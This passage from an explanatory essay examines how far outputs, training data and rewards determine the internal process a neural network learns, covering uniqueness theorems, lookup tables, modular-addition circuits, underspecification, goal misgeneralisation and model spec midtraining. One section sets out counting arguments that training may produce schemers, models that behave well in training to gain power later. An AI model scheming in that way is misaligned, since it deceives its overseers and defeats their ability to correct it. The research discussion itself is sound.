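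Their proof uses the shape of the function. The graph of a ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces joined along folds. Units in the first layer produce straight folds, and folds from the second layer bend where they cross those from the first. If the folds cross often enough, an observer can work out which layer produced each one. If they rarely cross, the observer cannot tell whether a straight fold came from the first layer or the second.

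Redundant units are not the only source of ambiguity in ReLU networks. Suppose that a network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = x. One ReLU unit cannot do this, because its output is flat on one side, but two can:

x = s + max(0, x − s) − max(0, s − x)

The equation holds for any number s. The first unit is active for all positive inputs when s = 0, but only for inputs above 100 when s = 100. So even though the network is minimal, its input-output function does not determine where its units switch on.

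This example depends on an exact cancellation, which small changes to the weights would destroy. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, construct minimal ReLU networks that remain ambiguous even after small changes to every weight. They also prove a positive result that is much more general than Phuong and Lampert's. For every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer, there is a whole region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. Whether a ReLU network's function determines its weights therefore depends on which weights the network has.

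### Where the assumptions fail for large models

The uniqueness theorems compare systems within one family, assume that no unit is redundant, and require exact outputs over a continuous range of inputs. Long division, the table and the sum in the divisibility example can agree on every whole number without contradicting the theorems, because they are not networks of the same form and whole numbers do not form a continuous range. Large trained models meet the theorems' assumptions poorly.

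A target alone does not specify an architecture, so the first assumption depends on knowing the architecture some other way, as a model's developer usually does. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input-output behaviour over any chosen period. Knowing the architecture also helps less when nobody has proved a uniqueness theorem for it. Grillo and Montúfar note that researchers have only started to classify the weight changes that preserve the function of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

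If two tanh units have the same incoming weight and offset, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so 1 and 2 work as well as 100 and −97. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, nothing it computes affects the output. Weights drawn at random produce such redundant units with probability zero, but Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may favour networks that have them, because the simpler functions these networks compute are appealing solutions.

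Spare units also connect solutions that would otherwise be separate. The 48 versions of a minimal three-unit network are isolated points, and moving gradually from one to another changes the function on the way. Adding a spare unit makes it possible to move between them without changing the function. The spare unit's incoming weight and offset first change to match those of another unit. That unit's outgoing weight then shifts gradually to the spare, and the other unit becomes the new spare. Farrugia-Roberts proves that one spare unit is enough to connect all equivalent parameter settings in this way. If half the units are spare, at most seven straight-line moves connect any two of these settings.

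Exact measurement is harder still to achieve. A tanh unit with an outgoing weight of 0.001 contributes at most 0.001 to the network's output in either direction, so changing its incoming weight and offset can shift the output by at most 0.002. An observer who measures outputs less precisely than that cannot recover those two numbers, although by the theorem perfect measurements would reveal them. In this example, networks with nearly the same function need not have nearly the same weights. Phuong and Lampert call the question of whether they must "inverse stability" and distinguish it from their own.

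Language models also take in sequences of tokens, which are discrete, whereas the argument from poles needs a continuous range of inputs. Uniqueness is still possible with discrete inputs. *On the equivalence of two-layered perceptrons with binary neurons* proves a uniqueness result for certain networks whose inputs and units take only two values, in the limit where the inputs greatly outnumber the hidden units. But a similar theorem may not hold for every system with discrete inputs.

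Even for a network that satisfies all the assumptions, the theorems show only how much someone could learn from the exact function it computes, including every output to the last decimal place. A developer's target is usually far less detailed and states only the right answer. For example, a network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 for the number 16 and one that gives it 0.99 can both meet the target for divisibility by 4, but they compute different functions and so must have different weights.

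### Lookup tables and limits on size and time

If systems are not restricted to one family of networks, a system can match any finite list of outputs by storing it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used this fact to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He considered the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time and tries to tell them apart.

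Block imagined that programmers had listed every possible conversation of the right length in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a first remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. After each later remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and again types the next line, until the time is up. Its replies would always make sense, although it only looks them up.

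Block's view of intelligence excludes the lookup table but leaves many other processes open. He also imagined Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work differently. One species might draw inferences directly from English sentences, for example, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logical form explicit. Block considered it chauvinistic to deny that such Martians are intelligent.

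Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The objection matters for defining intelligence, but it does not affect the narrower point that a table can supply a complete set of sensible replies.

A more practical objection is that nobody could build the table. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque calculated how big a table would be needed for a simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. He imagined a person who cannot add but has a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and eventually reaches an entry that contains the sum. The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, while Levesque puts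 the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰ (the more usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰). A partial book with 10²⁰ entries would have only a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a randomly chosen list of numbers.

Levesque's second book, the size of a pamphlet, contains a ten-by-ten table of sums of single digits and instructions for adding a column, writing down the last digit of the result, and carrying the rest to the next column. A person using either book would get the same sums, but only the pamphlet is small enough to exist. Levesque argues that a person who memorised it would actually have learned to add.

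Levesque's argument does not refute Block's claim about what is possible in principle, although he regards that sort of possibility as empty. The argument matters more for specifying a system that has to run on a real computer, because a limit on size indirectly restricts the process. "Add these numbers using at most a gigabyte of memory" excludes the enormous book, even though it does not mention carrying, columns or tables.

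Such a limit may still allow many processes. The pamphlet's table has 100 entries because it covers every pair of single digits. A table for pairs of two-digit blocks has 10,000 entries, and one for pairs of three-digit blocks has a million. All of these fit easily into a gigabyte, and each requires a different mix of lookups and carries. The limit also doesn't determine whether the system works down each column or adds the first two numbers before turning to the third.

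How much a size limit excludes also depends on the task. For divisibility by 4, the table of endings has only 100 entries, so almost any limit would permit it. Divisibility by 2²⁰ (1,048,576) depends on the last twenty digits, so the table would need 10²⁰ entries. A system with an ordinary amount of memory would have to do some arithmetic instead.

A time limit can also rule out correct methods. One way to test whether a twelve-digit number is divisible by 4 is to keep subtracting 4 until less than 4 is left. This needs almost no memory, but it can take about 250 billion subtractions, so a limit of a thousandth of a second would exclude it on any ordinary processor. A feed-forward network has a built-in limit of this kind, because it can perform only as many successive steps as it has layers. A ten-layer network therefore cannot carry a remainder through a forty-digit number one digit at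 a time, but it could examine the last two digits, or process blocks of digits in parallel and combine the results.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can work out how trained networks solve some small tasks. One is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as when four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. If the fixed number is 59 instead of the clock's 12, there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs, so a developer can write out the correct answer for every pair. A small network could also store a table that short, so a size limit would not by itself rule out memorisation.

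*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) examined small transformers that had learned this task. The networks represented each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/59, where the frequency k is a whole number, the number of times the numbers from 0 to 58 go round the circle. A network normally used several frequencies at once. The researchers found two different ways of combining the points for a and b.

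Earlier work had already described the clock. It adds the two angles, as someone might add hours on a clock face, by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

The pizza takes the average of the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between them is

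cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor gives the direction halfway between the two angles, and the first determines how far the midpoint lies from the centre. On a clock face, 1 + 1, 8 + 6 and 9 + 5 all come to two o'clock. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies in the direction of 1 and the other two lie in the direction of 7, so all three are on the same line through the centre. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line, and the lines divide the clock face into slices, like a pizza.

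To identify the line, the network needs only sums and absolute values, which ReLU units can provide because |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u). The resulting score is approximately

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock score, but the first depends on the difference between a and b. When the two points are opposite, as 10 and 4 are on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre, which does not indicate any line. No two of the 59 points are exactly opposite, but some come close. If a and b differ by 29, the first factor is only about 0.027 at frequency 1. At frequency 2 it is about 0.999, so a network that adds scores from several frequencies can still answer correctly.

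Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two apart. The score for the right answer varies with the distance between a and b in a pizza network, but not in an ideal clock network. They also checked whether the output responded equally to small changes in the two points, as it should if the network uses only their average. Networks with standard attention, which sets how much each token in a transformer draws on the others, tended toward the clock, while those whose attention the researchers held constant tended toward the pizza. Some networks ran versions of both in parallel, and others did something more complicated.

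In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) replied that the clock and the pizza are instances of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem says, for example, that a number's remainders after division by 3, 4 and 5 together determine its remainder after division by 60. Each remainder narrows the possibilities, and only one number from 0 to 59 fits all three.

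Since 59 is prime, it has no such factors, but waves can group the numbers in a similar way. At frequency 20, moving three places along the number line takes a point almost exactly once round the circle, because 20 × 3 = 60, one more than 59. Answers three apart therefore get nearly the same score, much as if the network had found the answer's remainder after division by 3. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the correct answer has the highest total when the network adds the scores together. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in simpler layered networks, including deep ones. They also predict that the number of features a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they report that experiments confirmed this.

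The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is general enough to cover both solutions, but it is more specific than "finds the right remainder somehow". It excludes a network that stores 3,481 separate answers, and one that adds digits in columns and then subtracts 59. But McCracken and colleagues have not refuted the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. One network can still lose most of its signal at a particular frequency when two points are nearly opposite, while another does not.

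### One picture, two sets of parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. The pictures, such as one of a skull, come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing among random variations. A small network draws each picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network with the same layout to reproduce the picture. The two outputs looked virtually identical.

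Each hidden unit also produces a number for every point, so Kumar and colleagues could display its activity as a picture. The units in the Picbreeder networks tended to show recognisable, reusable parts of the image, while those in the networks trained by gradient descent were much more disorderly. The researchers call such disorderly representations fractured when they split a single concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled when they mix aspects that should be independent.

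In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. Changing single weights in the trained network mostly distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to any part of a skull. This resembles Davies's test of revision for Evans's speakers, since two systems with the same present outputs respond differently to a change in one component.

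Sussmann's and Fefferman's theorems do not rule out such a result, because the networks match only approximately, on a finite grid of points, and do not use tanh throughout. Kumar and colleagues also compared only a handful of pictures, and the evolved networks had a different history in several ways: they grew gradually, people selected them, and no one set the final picture as a goal in advance. The comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference in representations. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured representations also weaken generalisation and creativity in large models, but a few small networks that draw pictures are weak evidence for that. They are good evidence that networks with the same layout and nearly the same outputs can have very different internal representations.

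### Choosing what counts as the same process

Whether clock and pizza networks follow the same process has no answer until someone says which differences matter.

| What a specification might compare | Do a clock network and a pizza network agree? |
|---|---|
| The answer for every pair | Yes |
| The score for the right answer | No, only the pizza score depends on a − b |
| The overall plan, in which several frequencies narrow down the answer | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
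| The operation that combines two points | No, one multiplies and the other averages |
| The individual weights | No, and two clock networks may also differ |

Pylyshyn's notion of strong equivalence leaves this choice open, because it depends on which operations count as basic. Clock and pizza are different algorithms if multiplying two coordinates is a basic operation, but they may be the same if combining two points on a circle is. The uniqueness theorems don't settle the choice either, because they compare weights, and someone who knows every weight still has to decide whether to describe the network in terms of weights, frequencies or remainders.

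In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that there is one correct way to divide a neural network into parts, though many researchers who study the insides of networks have looked for one. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without supposing that only one of these levels contains the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues think that the useful level for a network likewise depends on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

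On their argument, whether two networks use the same process is a question of fact rather than taste once a developer has chosen a level at which to compare them. A requirement that a network combine several frequencies would permit both the clock and the pizza algorithms but exclude a memorised table. A requirement that its confidence not depend on the distance between a and b would also exclude the pizza algorithm.

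## How much training data settles about the regularities a system uses

A developer could write out the right answer to all 3,481 sums in the modular addition task, but most tasks have far too many inputs for that. Nobody can list every possible photograph and state what it shows, for example. So a specification usually consists of some labelled examples and leaves the right answers for all other inputs unstated.

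Suppose a system receives four bits and answers yes or no. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs, and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions from inputs to answers. Each label rules out half of the functions that still fit, so training data that labels ten of the inputs leaves 2⁶ = 64 functions. On each of the six unlabelled inputs, 32 of these functions give yes and 32 give no.

Some of the 64 are rules that a person might have meant. Perhaps the developer wants a yes whenever the first bit is 1, but the six unlabelled inputs happen to include all four that begin with 10. The rule "yes if the first two bits are both 1" then also fits all ten labels. Like the divisibility shortcut, it makes no mistakes in training, but it is wrong on a quarter of all inputs.

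Both rules fit the data, so which one the system learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some fitting solutions over others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* gives the example of a learner who hears that "1,2 -> 3" is valid and guesses that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too, because it continues along the number line. A learner who took the arrow to mean addition would expect "3,4 -> 7". No bias is best for every task. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved roughly that if any function could have produced the data, every learning method does equally well on average. In the four-bit case, any way of filling in the six missing answers gets an average of three right across the 64 functions.

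### Equally accurate models that fail differently

Developers normally check a trained model on held-out data, examples from the training distribution that they did not use in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on this check.

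The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic forecast with two unknown numbers. Each infected person passes the disease to β others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days. Infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.4 and D = 10 and when β = 1.3 and D = 1. But at the peak, about 40% of the population is infected in the first case and about 3% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

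D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On held-out photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings. Pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of these images, compared with about 25% of ordinary photographs from the same categories.

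These failures have a different cause from those of a model that learns a shortcut because it improves accuracy on the training data. In one medical data set, doctors had drawn surgical ink around skin lesions they thought were cancerous. A model that ignored the ink would have been less accurate on that data, so identical training runs should all have learned to use it. If identical runs fail in different ways, the training data have not settled which regularity the model uses.

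The same thing happens with language. D'Amour and colleagues took five copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned each one 20 times, meaning that they trained it further on the narrower task of scoring how similar two sentences are. The resulting models agreed closely with human scores, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured whether each model found "a doctor is walking" closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

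McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on held-out examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on shared words will classify it as an implication. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

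McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points, and that a network with weak biases is about equally likely to reach any of them. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that some of the 100 models used syntax with moderate success, while others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The two groups also lay in separate basins, regions of low loss separated by higher loss, so a run that has settled in one is unlikely to cross into the other.

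Differences between runs can also come from chance when the test set is small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. A bigger test set would therefore remove most of the smaller model's variation but not most of the larger model's. The gap between 0% and 66% that McCoy and colleagues found is far too wide to be noise of this kind.

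Repeated runs do not always diverge. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three language models with different seeds on grammatical judgements in 3,264 test conditions. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a learning score from 0 to 1, and the gap exceeded 0.160 in only a tenth of the conditions. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) suggests that instability occurs near the limit of what a model can learn. It studied small models that learn parity rules, which concern whether a count is odd or even. Repeated runs learned the easier rules at nearly the same time, but near the limit they differed in when they learned the rule and whether they learned it at all.

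Agreement between runs is still weak evidence that they use the intended regularity, since a hundred runs could all rely on surgical ink. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) looked for models that agree for different reasons by training several at once and penalising them for being sensitive to the same features of an image. Three of the models gave identical answers to most questions about photographs, such as whether the man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses, but relied on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy cannot identify the model that will do best on a different kind of data unless the developer makes further assumptions. The right feature depends on the task. Shape matters more than background for recognising a bird, but colour may matter more than shape for a traffic sign.

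Training many copies and keeping the one that passes a harder test doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how well image classifiers trained from different random seeds resist small changes to a picture. Classifiers that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also tended to do well on another, but for images of frost on Mars, the correlation between test sets fell as low as 31.1%.

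### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The specification is a rule for giving rewards, and the system encounters only the rewards it gives in situations that arise during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that when the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and went to its old location.

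Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had earned the same rewards throughout training. Researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was not the intended one. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two similar cases. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Gopher, a language model that could ask for the values of unknown variables before working out an expression, asked a needless question when the expression had no unknown variables.

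The claim that the agent wants to reach the end of the level is a guess from its behaviour. A simpler habit, such as running right whenever possible, might produce the same behaviour. The experiment shows that the agent did not rely on the coin's position as intended, but it does not identify exactly which regularity the agent used instead.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices more systematically. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, rewarding each for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. This reward does not indicate whether redness or the cross shape matters. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, across all 276 possible pairs.

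Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairs set aside for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Most of the agents had trained on two goals in succession, and features of the first goal kept some of their influence after training on the second. If the goals shared a feature, that feature became more influential, and the agent learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. The order of the two goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably. The agents were small and the mazes simple. Still, the results suggest that when the reward does not determine which goal an agent learns, the goal need not be arbitrary, since Brown and Young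 could predict many of the preferences from the training history alone.

Training data can fit more than one goal even when every label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns to answer questions from labels supplied by a human engineer. If the labels are all correct, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the engineer would give" fit the data equally well. Both rules would also fit any further correct labels from the same engineer. To distinguish them, the developer needs a question that the engineer would get wrong and a correct label for it from another source.

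### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also governs falling apples and tides. Both descriptions can predict where a planet will be next, so training a network on planetary positions is a good test of which regularity it picks up.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, supplying the correct force at 1% of the points. A network that relied on Newton's law should be able to work out the rest from so few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

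Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer on a larger set of forces and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same program found Newton's law every time when it was given the predictions of a control model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

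That formula does not contain the distance, and its value always lies between 0.54 and 1. The simulated orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 times the distance between the Earth and the sun, so 1/r² alone varies by a factor of nearly 20,000. The formula seems more like the closest fit a search program could find to predictions that follow no simple law than like an alternative law of gravity. The experiment is strong evidence that the network had no usable version of Newton's law, but weaker evidence about what it used instead.

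Experiments with the board game Othello offer a better clue. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from games to predict the next move. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. In a separate test, networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Predicting a legal move requires information about the board only so far as it affects which moves are legal.

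In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed to learn Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network started with no information about which bins were neighbours, and only partly learned this during training. Liu and colleagues instead built networks that took coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the networks received.

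| | 100 past positions | 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately the researchers could read the force from the network's activity (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| How accurately they could read the shape of the ellipse (R²) | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Accuracy over long predictions | Higher | Lower |

Given 100 positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have. Given two, which is enough to estimate a planet's position and velocity, it seems to have computed the force. This interpretation is still tentative, because a quantity can be readable from a network's activity without the network using it. But the last row shows why a developer could not count on training to find Newton's law. The ellipse-fitting network predicted positions better, because a long record smooths out noise, and the loss measured only the accuracy of those predictions.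 Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike those in training.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a comparable result for language models. The researchers trained models on abstract rules and varied how often particular tokens filled particular roles in a rule. If a token always filled the same role, a model could learn either the rule or the token's usual role. They then tested the models with the assignments reversed. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens, with every token tied to its role, failed. Models with a larger vocabulary passed, however strongly training had tied tokens to roles. One possible reason is that a larger vocabulary lengthens the list of each token's usual role but not the rule.

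### The argument from counting

These experiments illustrate a more general worry. Some AI safety researchers have argued that training will usually produce an unintended strategy simply because so many unintended strategies fit the training data.

1. Many internal strategies score equally well on the training signal.
2. Only a few of them are the strategy the developer intended.
3. Training is about as likely to produce any one of them as any other.
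4. So training will probably produce an unintended strategy.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an early version of this argument, applied to trained systems that pursue objectives of their own. It argues that if the training environment contains too little information to distinguish between many possible objectives, most systems that do well in training will have a wrong objective. The paper leaves premise 3 unstated, but the step from "most of the systems" to "probably this system" requires it.

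In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) applies the argument to schemers, models that behave well in training because they expect this to help them gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while only a fairly narrow range of goals would lead it to behave well for other reasons. So there are "more" schemers that do well in training, and other things being equal, we should expect training to find one. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think that training would avoid it.

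Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, object that the same reasoning implies that trained networks should almost never generalise. A network that generalises must give particular answers to new inputs, whereas one that has only memorised its training data can give any answers. Far more functions fall into the second group, so by premise 3 training should almost always produce one of those. In the four-bit case, the network would have a one in 64 chance of learning the intended function, and would on average be right on only half of the unlabelled inputs. But real networks do generalise, and BERT's accuracy of about 84% on new sentence pairs would be almost impossible if training chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data.

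The objection refutes premise 3 as a general rule about functions. A defender of the argument can instead count settings of the weights, since training adjusts weights and many settings can compute the same function. But then the number of unintended functions is not enough to support the argument, because a single function could take up more of the space of weights than a million others together.

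### Which solutions training favours

Even for a single artificial unit, random weights can produce some functions far more often than others. Suppose a unit receives four bits, x₁ to x₄, and answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ is greater than zero. If each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, all four are negative with probability 1/16, and the unit then answers no to every input. If all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four bits were equally likely, that function would have probability 1/65,536. The unit cannot compute some other functions with any weights, such as answering yes exactly when the number of 1s is odd.

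Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, studied the same effect in deeper networks with seven input bits. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers wrote each function's outputs as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and called the function simple if the string was highly compressible. Networks with random weights computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. The researchers could weaken this preference by changing the spread of the initial weights, and the networks then generalised worse when the target function was simple.

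The strength of the preference for simple functions also matters. Roughly 2ᴷ functions need K bits to describe, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If a network's weights give each K-bit function a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and each level of complexity has about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found a balance of this kind. They could also predict fairly accurately which functions gradient descent would find, by combining this preference with how well each function fitted the data.

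This changes the calculation for two rules that fit the training data equally well. Under the same idealised preference,

probability of shortcut ÷ probability of intended rule = 2^(K of intended rule − K of shortcut)

If each extra bit of description halves a rule's probability, a shortcut that is ten bits shorter than the intended rule is 1,024 times as likely, and one that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. The millions of complicated unintended functions then have little probability, even together, and the main danger comes from a few simple ones. Brown and Young's agents did not choose between objects by an arbitrary rule, and the CoinRun agent's destination was as easy to describe as the coin.

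So the conclusion of the counting argument can be true in a particular case even though premise 3 is false. It depends on whether some unintended regularity is both accurate in training and easier for the network to learn than the intended one. In Carlsmith's case, the number of goals that could motivate scheming does not settle how likely scheming is. We would also need to compare how easily training reaches those goals with how easily it reaches the intended ones, and evidence about seven-bit functions is not enough to make that comparison.

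"Simple" also has to mean simple for the network in question. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) points out that most measures of complexity are hard to apply and too coarse to distinguish one architecture from another, so developers still choose architectures largely by trial and error. A network can also favor different patterns than people do. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), language models given examples of a numerical function in the prompt leaned toward rougher functions than people would expect, though further training could shift this tendency.

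The mismatch has practical effects in preference models, networks that learn from human choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use them to score other models during training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features such as length that adds no content. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the preference models' choices but −0.12 with people's. The paper traced part of this difference to the training data, where such features were associated with answers people had preferred.

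Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to a different assumption in the argument, that a loss or reward expresses a goal which the trained system either adopts or misses. He compares a loss to a chisel, because each update shapes the system by strengthening or weakening the computations that produced its behaviour, and the loss need not resemble the result. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, without caring about lifted paws for their own sake. A loss might therefore produce the intended goal even if it describes that goal badly, or fail to produce it despite describing it perfectly.

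If Turner is right, the set of systems with a low loss is the wrong set to count, because it leaves out the path training takes. Brown and Young's results support him on this point, since agents trained on the same two goals in different orders could end up with different preferences. But a developer who wants to use the loss to shape a system needs to know which computations each update will strengthen. In CoinRun, every reward could have strengthened either running toward the coin or running toward the end of the level, and the developer could not have told which from the rewards alone.

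## Specifying the regularities by stating reasons

A reason such as "because 100 is a multiple of 4" narrows a written specification, but does not affect a system that learns only from labels or rewards, as the CoinRun agent did. Language models learn from text, so a developer can include the reason in their training data.

### How a written reason reaches the weights

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not yet answer questions as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations and often finish with reinforcement learning.

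One way to add reasons is to train the model on articles, memos and forum posts, usually written by other language models, that discuss how the assistant behaves and why. If one of these documents contains the sentence "The assistant recommends cream cheese because most people can afford it," training on it raises the probability of the words after "because", given the words before. This step does not score the assistant's recommendations to users. It changes what the network predicts about the assistant, and later training on conversations may build on that.

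Reasons can also go into the training conversations. In fine-tuning, the loss often covers only the assistant's words, so a demonstration in which the assistant only states its choice gives the model very little to learn from. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations of 300 to 1,200 tokens in which the assistant's answer took up about 2%, or roughly 6 to 24 tokens. If the answer also weighs the options, the loss covers that reasoning too, and a model inclined to write different reasons for the same choice gets a higher loss. This shapes what the model writes, but something other than the written reason can still determine its choice.

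Both kinds of text can start from a model spec, a document in which a developer states how its model should behave and, often, why. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic has written a constitution for its model Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trace some of the differences between the two to a disagreement about method. One approach teaches a model to follow clear rules, while the other, which they connect with Claude's constitution, tries to cultivate values and judgement that the model can apply where no rule fits, and so relies more on explanation. The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI's document also contains broad principles, such as "assume best intentions", that a model can apply only by judging each case.

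### Two reasons for preferring cream cheese

Li and colleagues tested whether the reasons in a spec can determine what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. Their method, model spec midtraining, trains the model on many different documents about its spec after pretraining and before the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations of the desired behaviour.

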